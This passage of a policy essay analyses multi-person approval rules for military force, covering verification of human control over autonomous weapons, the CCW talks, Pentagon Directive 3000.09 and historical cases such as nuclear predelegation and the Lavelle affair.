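| Trace of a violation | Wounds, residue and witnesses | Almost none outside the state's own command |
| Where the line lies | Any gas is a violation | At three people, though two or four would be just as natural |
| Reply in kind | A gas attack on the violator | The rival drops its own approvals |
| Harm from the reply | Casualties and contaminated ground | A higher risk of accidents and fast escalation |
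| What the rival wants anyway | Often to avoid gas | Possibly to have fewer approvals |

### What a rival can observe

A missile does the same damage whether three people approved it or one, so a skipped approval would leave no physical evidence for investigators to test. Gas use is far easier to detect than a skipped approval, yet investigators took two years to trace one tear gas grenade in Ukraine to a Russian drone.

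Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, make the problem worse. An article in Lawfare contrasts them with nuclear programmes, where enriching uranium takes rows of centrifuges that others may discover. Autonomy is mostly software, so an autonomous weapon can look the same as a remotely operated one and may differ from it by only a single setting. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) adds that public information does not always show how far people were involved in a particular attack.

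Approval rules leave some evidence. A constitution may specify who must consent, spies may describe what happens in practice, and a government that responds to an attack within seconds cannot have consulted its cabinet. To frighten a rival, a state might even announce that it has dropped an approval requirement, much as Lithuania publicised its departure from the cluster munitions convention. But officials may ignore a written rule, and a response may be slow even if nobody asked for consent.

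### Why the threat to match is weak

Suppose state A stops requiring three approvals and its rival, B, finds out. B can threaten to do the same, but dropping the rule would harm A only if B's forces then launched by mistake or escalated before A could calm the crisis. That harm could be enormous between nuclear powers, so A has some reason to care how B makes decisions.

If B would gain by dropping its approvals, it will probably drop them whatever A does, and A gets nothing in return for keeping its own. If B would lose by dropping them, because it also fears accidents, it has little reason to carry out a threat to drop them in response to A. The main exception is a security dilemma. If A drops its approvals and can strike faster, B might cut its own for fear of losing its forces before all its officials have consented. But B is reacting to how fast it believes A can strike, and it may believe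 the worst even if A keeps every approval.

Under the earlier condition, retaliation can sustain a limit only if δq(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R), where q is the chance that the rival notices a violation and responds. With the earlier payoffs of T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, a q of 0.02 requires a δ of about 0.98. Even a perfectly patient government would have to expect the rivalry to last about 50 months. If the response is also only a quarter as harmful, so that R − P is 0.5, the required δ rises to about 0.995, and the government would have to expect the rivalry to last about 200 months.

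Some rivalries do last that long, so a small q alone does not rule out restraint. False suspicion is a bigger obstacle. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each month that B wrongly concludes that A has dropped its approvals and responds. With the original payoffs and a q of 0.02, restraint is then not worthwhile at any δ below 1 in the version of the model that allows for mistakes.

A state that faces no chance of a response from other states will keep its approval rule only if dropping it would bring no net gain. So either an agreement must make violations easier to notice, or the state must have its own reasons to keep the rule.

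### The Biden-Xi statement

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said in *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, China's official summary made the same point.

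The statement draws a clear line, since "no machine decides" leaves less room for argument than a rule about how many officials must approve a launch. It may also help people in either government who oppose automating a launch, because they can quote their own president.

But the commitment is a single sentence that provides no way to check whether either side complies and does not specify how many humans must agree. A president who can order a launch alone satisfies it, so a state could abolish every other approval without breaking its word. Both leaders had good reason to want human control even without the commitment, because a leader who hands the decision to a machine gives up some of his own power.

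### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so any party can block a rule. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts drafted elements of a possible agreement. Their working text, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), included a clause on "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

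The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The United States argues, among other things, that fixed standards could weaken its forces against adversaries who face no such limits. This common objection to one-sided restraint is particularly hard to answer here because nobody can show the Americans whether their adversaries require human approval.

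The draft the experts took up in August still required that the way autonomous weapons function be traceable and explainable. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged governments to keep that requirement. The final report, adopted by consensus in September, affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, but it leaves out traceability, explainability, predictability and reliability. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. Traceability would have helped investigators reconstruct an attack, although the draft applied it to the weapon rather than to the people approving its use.

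Several participants wanted states to decide for themselves what control means. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair had shortened one paragraph to avoid "dictating or interfering in internal matters". In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye put on record that the text did not require constant direct human control or the sharing of source code, and that it understood the text to allow autonomous functions within limits a person had authorised beforehand. This resembles predelegation, in which subordinates are permitted in advance to use force without asking again, except that here the subordinate is a machine. According to the transcript for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said the following week that states should choose the forms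 and methods of control.

That conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The experts may still recommend a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the Red Cross as saying that 163 states had called for negotiations the month before.

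The advantage of consensus is that Russia and the United States would have agreed to any resulting rule, whereas neither joined the mine treaty. But even a binding version of the September text would require only some human control, which a single officer could provide.

### Proposals to verify human control

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) begins with the familiar worry that a state that violates a treaty may gain an advantage in war over one that complies. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, from ICRAC, a committee of researchers working on robot arms control, suggests checking for human control instead of trying to prove that a weapon has no autonomy. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) argues that secure records could help prove that people controlled attacks by armed uncrewed vehicles.

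A record of this kind might show who gave each command, when, and what they saw at the time. The government would keep it secret but publish a hash, a short code computed from the record that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. After a disputed attack, the government could let inspectors compare the record with the hash. A government that could not produce a matching record would look guilty, so the rival would not have to catch a violation as it happened.

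Inspecting records works better for verifying one approval than several. Three log entries show that someone used three sets of credentials, but not that three people considered the strike or that any of them could safely have refused. After a nuclear attack, there might be nobody left to inspect the records.

Other proposals call for inspecting the weapon itself. CSET's *AI Verification*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes inspecting hardware for AI chips and the subsystems they control, hashing approved software, and monitoring the system's electromagnetic emissions afterwards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) casts doubt on such methods. Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements, such as the neutron readings that distinguished types of missile under an American-Soviet treaty, but there is no comparable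 way to detect harmful behaviour by an AI system in advance. Even a perfect inspection would not show whose consent was required to use the weapon.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers adding devices to military systems that would let each side check how the other's AI makes decisions. A state could stop the checks at any time, but the paper argues that they might still last if both sides wanted them and could respond in kind. The other side could see the checks stop, whereas it could not see a skipped approval. But each government would have to let a rival verify the inside of its weapons, and the paper leaves open how to do this without revealing too much. By comparison, Uppsala University (2026) finds that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight at all.

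### What protects one leader's control

*How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper from the think tank cep, concludes that Western rules on human control make strategic sense only alongside verifiable international commitments, because otherwise the states that keep them accept a disadvantage that other states don't. But most governments have at least one reason of their own to want approvals, so these rules can make sense even without such commitments.

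Leaders want to control their own forces. Legro mentions permissive action links, the locks that keep anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code, as a measure against unwanted escalation. A leader values such a lock whatever his rivals do, because it stops subordinates from starting a war without him. But he has reason to oppose a rule that limits his own power, such as one that requires him to get a general's consent.

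Fear of coups often has the same effect. A ruler who distrusts his officers may require two of them to act together, but he has little reason to put himself under the same rule. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that if a country's military is largely AI-based, whoever controls the AI systems will in effect control the country. Soldiers can refuse to join a coup, so replacing them with machines would make the remaining approvals more important. Legislators who fear that the leader might seize power therefore have good reason to demand several approvers at the top, but the demand will work only if they can make him accept it.

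Legal liability mainly ensures that someone is responsible. According to the Lieber Institute, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the United States maintains that commanders and operators remain accountable. One commander can meet that standard, and a court may find it easier to hold one person responsible than to divide the blame among five. The law protects a rule requiring several approvers only if it specifies who they are, such as a legislature, and officers risk punishment for acting without their approval.

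### What protects the consent of several people

A rule that binds the leader usually needs someone else who has both the reason and the power to insist on it. Rules meant to prevent accidental war are a partial exception, because the leader may also fear such a war. Legro recalls that when the American army searched a Sioux village in 1890, one rifle went off by accident and started the shooting at Wounded Knee. A leader who fears a similar accident on a larger scale may want others to check his own judgment too.

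Suppose a strike needs the approval of three people, each of whom would approve a strike on a false alarm one time in ten. If they judge independently, all three will approve only one time in a thousand. But if each also refuses a justified strike one time in ten, the state will carry out only 73 per cent of its justified strikes. A leader who fears a surprise attack more than a false alarm may think that too few. And if all three trust the same faulty screen and always respond alike, the chance of approving a strike on a false alarm is one in ten again.

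Haste can also make an approval useless. The Lieber Institute describes Israeli operators in Gaza spending as little as twenty seconds on each target proposed by a system called Lavender, often just confirming its recommendation, despite a reported error rate of 10 per cent. The Israeli army has disputed such accounts. If they are accurate, an approval step can remain formally required after it has largely stopped catching mistakes.

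Allies can in effect act as approvers, as they did when Washington consulted them about "hot pursuit" into China in 1950. Allied officers who share a headquarters can also see more of a state's decision-making than its enemies can, so they are more likely to notice a skipped approval. But an ally on the front line may want faster decisions because it fears help will come too late. The United States can also influence its allies, since its positions shape their doctrine and rules of engagement.

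Companies that supply military software have also made demands, but with less success. In a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the Pentagon resisted additional contractual limits on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's later agreement with OpenAI referred to existing policy on human control, which does not require several people to approve a strike.

Professional norms can support either kind of rule. Peeler notes for the Lieber Institute that armies tell soldiers to treat prisoners humanely "because that's what makes us different", a reason that applies even if the enemy does not. Officers could come to see a second person's approval the same way, and those who carry out the check would notice at once if someone removed it. But armed services also value obedience and dislike civilian interference. A missile crew might defend its own two-person check and still obey a leader who orders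 a launch without consulting his cabinet.

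## What happened to approval rules under pressure

Governments rarely publish their approval rules, so most evidence comes from declassified papers, leaks and investigations after a scandal. The best-documented early case is the American rule that only the president could order the use of nuclear weapons.

### Permission in advance, and then locks

By the mid-1950s Soviet bombers could reach Washington. A surprise attack could have killed the president or cut his communications before he ordered a response, leaving American commanders with no authority to retaliate. In May 1957 President Eisenhower therefore approved a policy of granting that authority in advance, known as predelegation. The detailed instructions, which took until December 1959, let a small group of senior commanders use nuclear weapons in response to certain kinds of attack if there was clearly no time to get a decision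 from the president or his successor.

Eisenhower feared that predelegation might lead somebody down the chain of command to do something foolish. His officials kept the instructions secret, partly because they worried about how allies would react. But predelegation can't discourage an enemy from trying to kill the president if the enemy doesn't know about it.

John F. Kennedy's administration inherited the instructions and disliked them. In January 1961 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a commander who faced a substantial Russian attack and could not reach the White House might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left the instructions in force, and Lyndon Johnson renewed them in 1964. During that year's campaign Johnson attacked his opponent, Barry Goldwater, for wanting to give NATO's commander discretion over tactical nuclear weapons, although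 senior commanders already had emergency authority from the president.

The original rule came back slowly and only in part. In October 1968, Johnson narrowed the instructions so that a conventional attack would not bring a nuclear response. Until then, an attack that killed the president or left him out of reach could have led to a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or came from only one of them. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, believed that some form of predelegation lasted into the 1980s.

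An approval rule can stay strict even under threat from a rival. In 1962 the Soviet defence ministry drafted an order that would have let its commander in Cuba use tactical nuclear weapons against an American landing if he lost contact with Moscow. The defence minister never signed it. When the missile crisis began in October, Moscow expressly told the commander not to use the weapons without its approval. The American and Soviet governments both feared losing contact with their forces, but in Cuba the Soviet leaders were evidently more afraid of a war they had not chosen.

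Kennedy also tightened control over American weapons in Europe. Members of Congress who toured NATO bases in late 1960 found allied aircraft on alert with American nuclear bombs already loaded. The United States was supposed to keep custody of the bombs, but at some bases its only safeguard was one young sentry with a rifle. On 6 June 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, including those meant for American units. Some officers objected that a lock might jam or delay a launch in war.

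The locks spread unevenly. The navy kept them off its missile submarines for the whole Cold War, arguing that a submarine might be unable to receive a code. Blair later wrote that the air force had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that entering them would not delay a launch. The air force has denied this. If Blair was right, the locks for years did not provide the protection that the civilians who ordered them believed they had.

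### The Lavelle affair

Johnson had stopped the bombing of North Vietnam in 1968, and the rule that followed was much simpler than the target lists from his Tuesday lunches. American aircraft could fly over the North to take photographs, and their escorts could attack only in "protective reaction", after anti-aircraft guns or missiles had fired on them or a radar had begun to track them. Any other attack needed approval from Washington.

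General John Lavelle took command of the air force in Vietnam in the summer of 1971, when North Vietnam was building up supplies and air defences for its coming invasion. It had also linked its radars, so a missile crew could aim with data from a distant station and a pilot might get almost no warning. Lavelle argued this put any aircraft over the North under threat from the moment it crossed the border. Between November 1971 and March 1972, his aircraft flew 28 missions (about 147 flights) that investigators later judged to have exceeded his authority.

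After an early raid, a crew reported that the enemy had not reacted. Lavelle told his staff they could not report this. Officers below him took the remark as an instruction, and their units began to invent enemy fire for the official record while keeping accurate reports separately. In February 1972 Lonnie Franks, a sergeant who had to process the false reports, wrote to his senator. The air force sent its inspector general, and within weeks Lavelle lost his command. At first the air force said he was retiring for personal and health reasons.

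The false reports deceived Lavelle's superiors but could not have deceived North Vietnam, whose gunners knew whether they had fired first. North Vietnam had nothing to gain by publicising the breach in technical detail, and it was about to invade anyway. It also had no similar rule of its own to suspend in response, so enforcement depended on an American sergeant and a senator.

The dispute over what Richard Nixon had permitted began decades later, when *Air Force Magazine* published transcripts of White House recordings in 2007. On 3 February 1972 Nixon had told his ambassador in Saigon that commanders could attack missile sites without waiting for them to fire, and should describe the attacks as protective reaction if anyone asked. That June, while Lavelle was facing Congress, Nixon said privately that he did not want the general to become a scapegoat, but he did not explain publicly what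 he had allowed. Lavelle had testified that the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, encouraged him in December 1971 to interpret the rules liberally.

In 2010 President Obama nominated Lavelle, who had died in 1979, for restoration to his former rank. The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee wanted more evidence, and the nomination lapsed. Their caution was reasonable, because the raids began three months before the recorded conversation, some of them hit targets other than missile sites, and no one on the recordings authorised false reports. But the recordings show that President Nixon was willing to evade the public version of his own rule.

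Lavelle's successor had to follow the rule strictly, but not for long. North Vietnam invaded the South at the end of March, and Nixon then authorised heavy bombing himself.

### Four American policies in twelve years

US rules for killing suspected terrorists outside recognised war zones have changed with almost every president. The enemies were groups such as al-Qaeda and its offshoots, which had no comparable approval rules.

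Obama's aides began writing rules for drone strikes in earnest before the 2012 election, partly because they worried about what a Republican successor might do with a programme that had no written limits, the *New York Times* reported at the time. In May 2013 Obama signed the Presidential Policy Guidance. It required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt, and the target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans. Lawyers and senior officials from several departments reviewed each person nominated as a target. If they disagreed, or if the target was American, the president made the decision.

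Commanders complained that the approval process took too long. In October 2017 Donald Trump replaced the existing guidance with a system in which the president approved a plan for a whole country and commanders then chose targets without White House review of each one. A target no longer had to pose an individual threat to Americans. Commanders still generally needed near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, though the plans could make exceptions.

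Joe Biden suspended Trump's system on his first day in office in January 2021 and required White House permission for most such strikes. His own October 2022 policy restored much of the 2013 procedure, with the president approving individual targets. In February 2025 CBS News reported that the new defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had signed a directive that again gave commanders wider authority to order airstrikes and raids.

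Obama's aides had wanted to bind a successor, but they failed because a president could sign a replacement policy without any other official's agreement. The effect of the changes on civilians is harder to judge. Presidents also changed how hard they fought in Somalia and Yemen, and a rise in strikes may reflect that decision more than the number of people who approved each strike.

### Israel after 7 October 2023

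On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked Israel and killed about 1,200 people. That afternoon, according to a December 2024 *New York Times* investigation, Israel's military command authorized mid-ranking officers to attack a wide range of targets in Gaza, including ordinary fighters, and to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In earlier wars, the newspaper reported, officers had often approved a strike only when they expected no civilian deaths. Sometimes they could risk five, and rarely ten or more. Strikes on senior Hamas leaders could now endanger more than a hundred people, with approval from higher up.

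The order therefore changed both who could approve a strike and how many civilian deaths an approver could accept. A general with a limit of 20 might have approved the same strikes as a colonel with the same limit, but more slowly. The delay would have mattered in a campaign that struck thousands of targets in its first weeks, because a few generals could not have looked at them all.

The officers the newspaper interviewed, most of them anonymously, said the command believed the country's existence was in danger and expected Hezbollah, the armed movement in Lebanon, to join the war. The army acknowledged changing its rules after the attack, and said the circumstances were unprecedented and its forces had consistently complied with the law. Israel began to tighten the limits in November 2023, and more strikes again needed a senior officer's consent, but the newspaper found that the limits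 stayed looser than before the war.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 of 2012, controls which weapons the armed forces may have and leaves the approval of each attack to other rules. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that, contrary to two common misconceptions, the directive does not ban autonomous weapons and does not require a "human in the loop", a phrase it never used. A Pentagon department that wants to develop such a weapon must pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption.

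In the current version, the review takes place twice. Before development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all approve. Before the weapon enters service, the same officials must approve again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. This is one of the few published American rules that require several people to consent. But the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, when pressure for speed is greatest.

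Whether a weapon needs the review depends on definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that a weapon counts as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Most semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review. The directive's examples of a group include a particular formation of enemy tanks. If a swarm of drones sets out to attack one formation and the tanks scatter before it arrives, it is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks. If they do, the operator's original choice covers much less of what happens.

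A commander could also move some weapons from one category to the other just by changing how crews use them. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, though operators have used it with a human making the final decision.

All weapons under the directive must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". Nobody has formally defined the phrase. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon, the surroundings and the time available. That is a fair argument, because a ship's defences against incoming missiles cannot wait for lengthy deliberation. But it also means that the required level of human judgment can fall without anyone breaking the rule. Garamone (2023) notes in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons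 System Directive* that the directive separately requires those who authorise or operate the weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

The January 2023 revision was mild. Breaking Defense reports that the text grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits on development. Human Rights Watch (2023) also found no radical change and called the revision an inadequate response to the dangers.

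Outsiders cannot easily check how the review works in practice. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so Americans knew no more than a foreign government about whether a given weapon had passed.

### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026, after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. It also barred companies from disabling AI models that the government had already deployed (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). This removed a crude veto that companies had over how the government used their models.

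Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected a week later in a letter to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis and was troubled by the memorandum's aim of "eliminat[ing] unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He feared that weaker testing would lead to deaths among American troops and civilians in host countries. He also argued that an enemy might deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing the wrong people, so that the host country would close its bases or airspace to American forces. He asked six questions, including whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory.

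Gallego cited competition with a rival as a reason for more checks, although it is usually used to argue for fewer. He reasoned that an enemy can exploit an unreliable weapon, but he did not show that any enemy was planning to do so.

Gallego had received no answer when he spoke to NOTUS the following week for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive has never required that, so the statement can only describe practice, and a promise about practice is easier to withdraw than a rule. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less worried than Gallego. He trusted the armed forces to put reliability first in the weapons they field, but thought Congress could make a difference by requiring by law that humans make the decision on using force.

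As of early December 2026 it was unclear whether the Pentagon had issued the revised directive. The deadline had passed three months earlier.

Hegseth's other orders show more clearly that the pressure is towards faster approval. A memorandum of 28 September, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, speeds up approvals for counter-drone equipment. Reviewers must finish legal reviews of such weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. One service may not repeat another's safety review unless a material change has created new risk.

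Much of this is sensible when cheap drones are killing soldiers, and the memorandum doesn't change the rules for using the equipment. But it makes refusal take more work, and there is less likely to be a second reviewer to catch a mistake in the first safety review.

Rules can also lose force without being repealed, for lack of staff. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, asked ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, which come from a 2021 memo and are separate from the directive. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds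 that the office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest.

### Congress and the new command

In the summer of 2026, several members of Congress tried to give the approval rules a firmer basis. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the text that the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted on 10 June for the 2027 defence authorisation act, the annual law on military policy. The text came mainly from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

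The text would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing senior review into law, but it barely narrows what "appropriate" means. Operators would need a way to intervene or stop the weapons, and the weapons would have to record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. AI could never decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but the text omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban AI from nuclear targeting. The text also urges the Pentagon to make the most of autonomous weapons.

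A law would still make a difference, because a defence secretary could no longer abolish the review by issuing a new directive. But the testing office that would have to check the weapons faced a proposed budget cut of two thirds. The House committee's weaker version told the Pentagon to update its own directive with many of the same issues in mind.

Congress had not passed a final act by early December, so its contents are not yet settled. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. An attempt to open debate in the Senate had failed a week earlier, and committee staff then began negotiating a compromise. Rosenberg and Rainey's *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (2026) reports that on 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards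 attaching the act to a spending bill and said the text might appear that weekend. If the act fails, both bills expire on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. Reed would then be in line to chair the Senate committee, so his text could well return.

Meanwhile, Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 that the Pentagon is building an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to supply autonomous and robotic systems to all the armed services. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

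The Autonomous Warfare Command is still a concept, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The president can establish it and notify Congress afterwards, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and some of the budget powers that Hegseth wants may require legislation. An internal memo of 30 November sets dates of 7 January for choosing a commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the memo lets the defence secretary delegate the powers available to him if Congress does not act.

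None of this changes who must approve an attack. But a large organisation whose success depends on fielding autonomous weapons quickly will have reason to press for a shorter review, much as the Royal Air Force pressed for the bomber offensive it had been built to carry out.

### Pressure from rivals and pressure from home

In most of these cases, the pressure on approval rules came from what a rival could do in war. Eisenhower acted because Soviet bombers could destroy Washington, a problem he would have faced however many approvals Soviet leaders needed to order an attack. Israel's command loosened its limits because of an attack and the fear of another. There is no good evidence in any of these cases that a government dropped approvals because its enemy had dropped similar ones.

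The argument based on rivals' actions is vaguest in the debate over autonomous weapons. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy had to account for what adversaries were doing. New Russian or Chinese weapons may well justify faster testing, but they are weak evidence that those countries have abandoned human approval. An impatient department would find the American changes attractive even if those countries still required it.

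At home, demands for speed usually loosened the rules, while leaders' wish for control sometimes strengthened them and sometimes weakened them. Kennedy ordered the locks partly because he wanted control, but for the same reason each new president rewrote the policy on strikes. The record probably overstates how often rules failed, because a rule that officers quietly follow for decades causes no scandal and leaves few documents.

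| Case | Approval rule | Pressure from a rival | Pressure for speed, convenience or control | Change | Did the rule return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use, 1957–59 | The president decides | Strong: a surprise attack could cut off Washington | Speed in an emergency | Senior commanders get authority in advance | Partly, from 1968 |
| Nuclear locks, 1962 | American custody of weapons in NATO | Indirect: Soviet forces were the reason for keeping aircraft on alert | Political control, against officers' wish for speed | Coded locks reinforce the rule | Tightened, though unevenly |
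| North Vietnam, 1971–72 | Attack only after an enemy reaction, unless Washington approves more | Moderate: linked radars and a military build-up | Convenience; Nixon's wish to avoid public dispute | Unauthorised raids and false reports | Briefly, until Nixon resumed heavy bombing |
| American strikes outside war zones, 2013–25 | Senior review of individual targets | Weak | Speed; each president's preferences | Loosened in 2017 and 2025 | Yes in 2022, then loosened again |
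| Israel, from October 2023 | Senior approval for riskier strikes | Strong: an attack, and fear of a second front | Speed and the number of targets | Mid-ranking officers gain authority | Partly, from November 2023 |
| Directive 3000.09, 2026 | Senior review before autonomous weapons are developed or fielded | Claimed, but hard to verify | Speed; control over suppliers | Rewrite ordered; result unclear | Undecided; a Senate bill would make the review law |
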